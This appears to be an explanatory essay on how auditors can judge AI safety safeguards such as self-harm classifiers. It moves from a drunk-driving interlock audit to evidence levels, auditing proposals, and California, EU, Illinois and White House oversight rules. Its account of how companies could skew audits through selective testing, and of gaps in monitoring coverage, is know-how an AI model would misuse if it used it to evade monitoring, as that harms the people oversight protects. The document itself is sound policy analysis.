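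The offence rate was 76% lower among enrolled drivers than among those who never enrolled. A less careful auditor could have attributed the whole difference to the programme and reported that it cuts reoffending by three quarters.

One problem with that claim is that the auditors counted offences over five years, but many people were enrolled for only part of that period. If the enrolled drivers had an average of 18 months to reoffend and the others had three years, the difference in yearly rates would be about 52%, not 76%. People who choose to enrol may also be more careful than those who don't. But enrolling lets people get their licences back sooner, so they may drive more, which would make the interlock look less effective than it is.

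The crash figures are even easier to misread. The rate fell from 14.8% before enrolment to 0.4% during it, but people enrol because of an impaired-driving incident, and some of those incidents were crashes, so the earlier rate would be high even if the interlock had no effect. The auditors also started counting pre-enrolment crashes in 2016, three years earlier than they did for the other groups.

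The auditors also reported missing data. Of the 406 drivers who crashed after completing the programme, half had an alcohol level of 0.08 or higher, but for another 46% the level was unrecorded, pending or unknown. The share at 0.08 or higher could therefore be from 50% to 96%.

They also broke down the total number of violations. A third of participants (14,306 people) committed 41,067 violations between them. Of those people, 47% had only one, while one person had 103. The most common violation was failing the first breath test and not taking another, and only 8.9% of those tests showed an alcohol level of 0.08 or more. With this breakdown, readers are much less likely to mistake the total for 41,067 very drunk drivers.

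The audit was specific about what the auditors could check directly, finding that the courts had failed to pay a required tax on 70% of interlock services. The auditors also took random samples of spending records, but warned that their sampling method did not allow them to project the results to all the records. For the effect of interlocks on reoffending, they cited outside research, including a 2014 federal review, so readers can tell which claims come from Minnesota's data.

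Legislators had asked about the programme's effect, and the auditors could probably have told them more by comparing yearly rates among drivers with similar records. Auditors are right to decline to draw a conclusion when the data can't support one, but they should still do the analysis that the data allows. An AI auditor with similar evidence would still do well to follow their example by publishing the flags, the number of users behind them and which records are missing, and by stating that this evidence doesn't establish whether the safeguard reduces harm.

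### Four levels of evidence

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the kind of evidence available. This table uses a hypothetical example of a self-harm classifier on a chatbot that had 1,000,000 conversations in September. Each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

| Evidence | The auditor may write | The auditor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Activation log only | "The log contains 5,000 self-harm flags for September." | "The classifier protected 5,000 people." |
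| Opportunities and settings | "The classifier checked 940,000 of 1,000,000 conversations and flagged 5,000, with the same threshold all month." | "The classifier checked 94% of dangerous conversations." |
| Independent samples or planted test cases | "The classifier flagged 150 of 200 planted messages that outside clinicians had judged dangerous." | "The classifier detects 75% of users in danger." |
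| Response and outcome data | "Among 4,000 flagged users who joined a randomised trial, 6% of those who got a faster review needed emergency care within a month, compared with 9% of the others." | "The safeguards make the chatbot safe for people in crisis." |

With only the activation log, the auditor can't even conclude that there were 5,000 dangerous conversations, because some flags may be false alarms. OpenAI's count of more than 100 directions to seek help is also a count of activations.

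In the second row, the auditor knows how many conversations the classifier should have checked, but not how many of them were dangerous. The 60,000 unchecked conversations might include very few or most of the dangerous ones. If flags rise from one month to the next, the auditor can check the settings to see whether a changed threshold or classifier could be the reason. OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of its internal agent activity goes unmonitored belongs in this row.

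In the third row, the 75% applies only to messages like the planted ones. If experts also read a random sample of real conversations, the auditor could add an estimate for real users, though it would miss those whose disguised messages also fooled the experts. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens both provide this kind of evidence.

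The three-point difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,000 users in each group, the true difference is probably between about 1.4 and 4.6 points. But the trial tested only faster review, not the whole safeguard. It also included only users whom the classifier had flagged and who agreed to take part, and users the classifier missed could be doing much worse.

Good outcome data can sometimes support a strong conclusion even when the log is poor, as the studies of reoffending did for interlocks. With a similar study of a chatbot, an auditor could conclude that a safeguard reduces harm, even without knowing how often it engages.

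The same limits apply to criticism. An auditor who has only an activation log can't claim that a safeguard fails or that most users get past it. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, highlights how little is known about how safeguards perform in real use. For many safeguards, an auditor can currently conclude only that nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how well they work.

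### Access and selective disclosure

An auditor can't get beyond the first row without access to a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. Depending on the audit, this could include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, some auditors might see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

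Outside assessors now sometimes get such access, but usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A company could use that influence to mislead without falsifying anything. Suppose its classifier detects 75% of one kind of message, and the company commissions five tests of 200 messages each. If it publishes only the best result, that result will average about 79% by chance alone. Choosing what to test can distort the result much more. If the classifier detects 95% of plainly worded messages and 40% of disguised ones, a company that limits the audit to plain wording can truthfully report a detection rate of 95%.

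Several of the proposals would make this harder:

- Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between the industry and auditing would have to wait before starting the new job.
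- Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.
- Published reports would follow a standard structure that includes the scope of the audit, and boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full version.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. A detection rate measured in March may be wrong by April if the company has replaced the classifier, so the audit report should name the classifier version the rate applies to.

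The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels", which mainly reflect how much the auditor has to take the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. The proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on company statements. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

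These levels are different from the four rows in the table. An auditor who could rule out deception might confirm that all 5,000 flags in a log are genuine entries and still not know how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed. A company might also provide excellent detection data that the auditor cannot verify. An audit report needs to state what kind of evidence the auditor used and how far the auditor depended on the company for it.

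Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing because they evaluate or insure AI systems. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but they also face the difficult question of who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body to oversee the auditors.

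### California's two chatbot laws

The law now requires some of this evidence, though often much less than an auditor would want. Under California's Senate Bill 243, an operator's annual report "shall include only" the referral count and the operator's protocols (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). An operator that wanted to report the number of conversations, users or missed cases would have to publish them elsewhere.

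The same law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, though Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An operator may therefore have a fairly good estimate of how many of its users express suicidal thoughts, which is needed to interpret the referral count, but the law keeps that estimate out of the official report.

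California's newer law, Adam's Law, requires more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. It also repeals SB 243's duties toward users an operator knows to be minors, including the reminders every three hours. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin.

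Operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots will need an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and then every two years. They will also need one before any major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires the auditor's report to include "documentation of the testing that was performed to evaluate the efficacy" of the operator's protective measures. This requires much more than a count of activations, and a good auditor could use it to ask for detection rates.

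But the law doesn't require a detection rate, set a minimum for one or make the auditor run any tests. An operator could document a test of only 20 obvious messages. The law also doesn't require operators to report what share of conversations the safeguards check, although California has required carmakers to report a comparable figure for emissions monitors for about two decades.

Some duties depend on the safeguard having worked. If an operator *determines* that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If the system misses the danger, the operator hasn't determined anything, and this duty may never arise. The Los Angeles Times reported that ChatGPT for Teens failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, including parental alerts. Even after July 2027, a missing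 alert in such a test would show that the safeguard had missed an opportunity to alert a parent, but not necessarily that the company had broken the law.

The rule on keeping conversations has a similar gap. An operator must keep records indicating a risk of self-harm, for at least three years, if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat or knows that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. If 100 children were in danger, and the system detected 60 and the operator notified their parents, the operator could delete the conversations of each of the other 40 unless it learned that the child had come to serious harm. An auditor who read only the preserved conversations would conclude that the system had detected nearly every case.

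The law requires operators to keep all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years. An auditor could argue that this includes a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the law doesn't settle the point. Operators and the state's attorney general must also set up ways for people to report incidents, which would give auditors some evidence from outside the log.

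The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general receives a longer summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This probably excludes many smaller companion apps.

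The audit section has two versions, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by January 2027. If it doesn't, the auditor must also describe the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the results under penalty of perjury. If it does, the section omits these requirements, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors separately.

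### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. High-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement, but these rules probably don't cover an ordinary companion chatbot.

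*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns these articles into a checklist of ways a company's logging can fall short. The log may leave out required kinds of event, lack fields such as the time or the output, or not identify which version of the system produced an entry. A company also fails if it logs only a sample of events or relies on staff to write entries by hand. A log that passed all these checks would give an auditor much of the evidence in the table's second row.

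However, the Act's logging rules don't require anyone to calculate coverage or a detection rate from the log. If a company deletes entries after the six-month minimum, an auditor who comes once a year will find only the most recent half of the year's entries. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including the logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

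### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the audit requirement begins a year later. California and New York already required developers to describe how they manage serious risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as Illinois's main addition.

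LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes a law that requires each large developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law's audit provisions include rules on access, record keeping and publication. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the audits "compliance audits", so how much evidence they produce will probably depend on what the developer has promised. If a developer commits to detecting 90% of planted requests for help with a biological weapon, the auditor will need to see test results. If it promises only to "monitor for misuse", an activation log might be enough to show compliance.

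President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

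The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to have an outsider assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is more demanding than California's referral count, because a proper assessment would have to measure detection and not just count flags. But the company decides what it intends, so a classifier designed to detect half of dangerous requests operates as intended even though it misses the other half.

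Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditors' findings.
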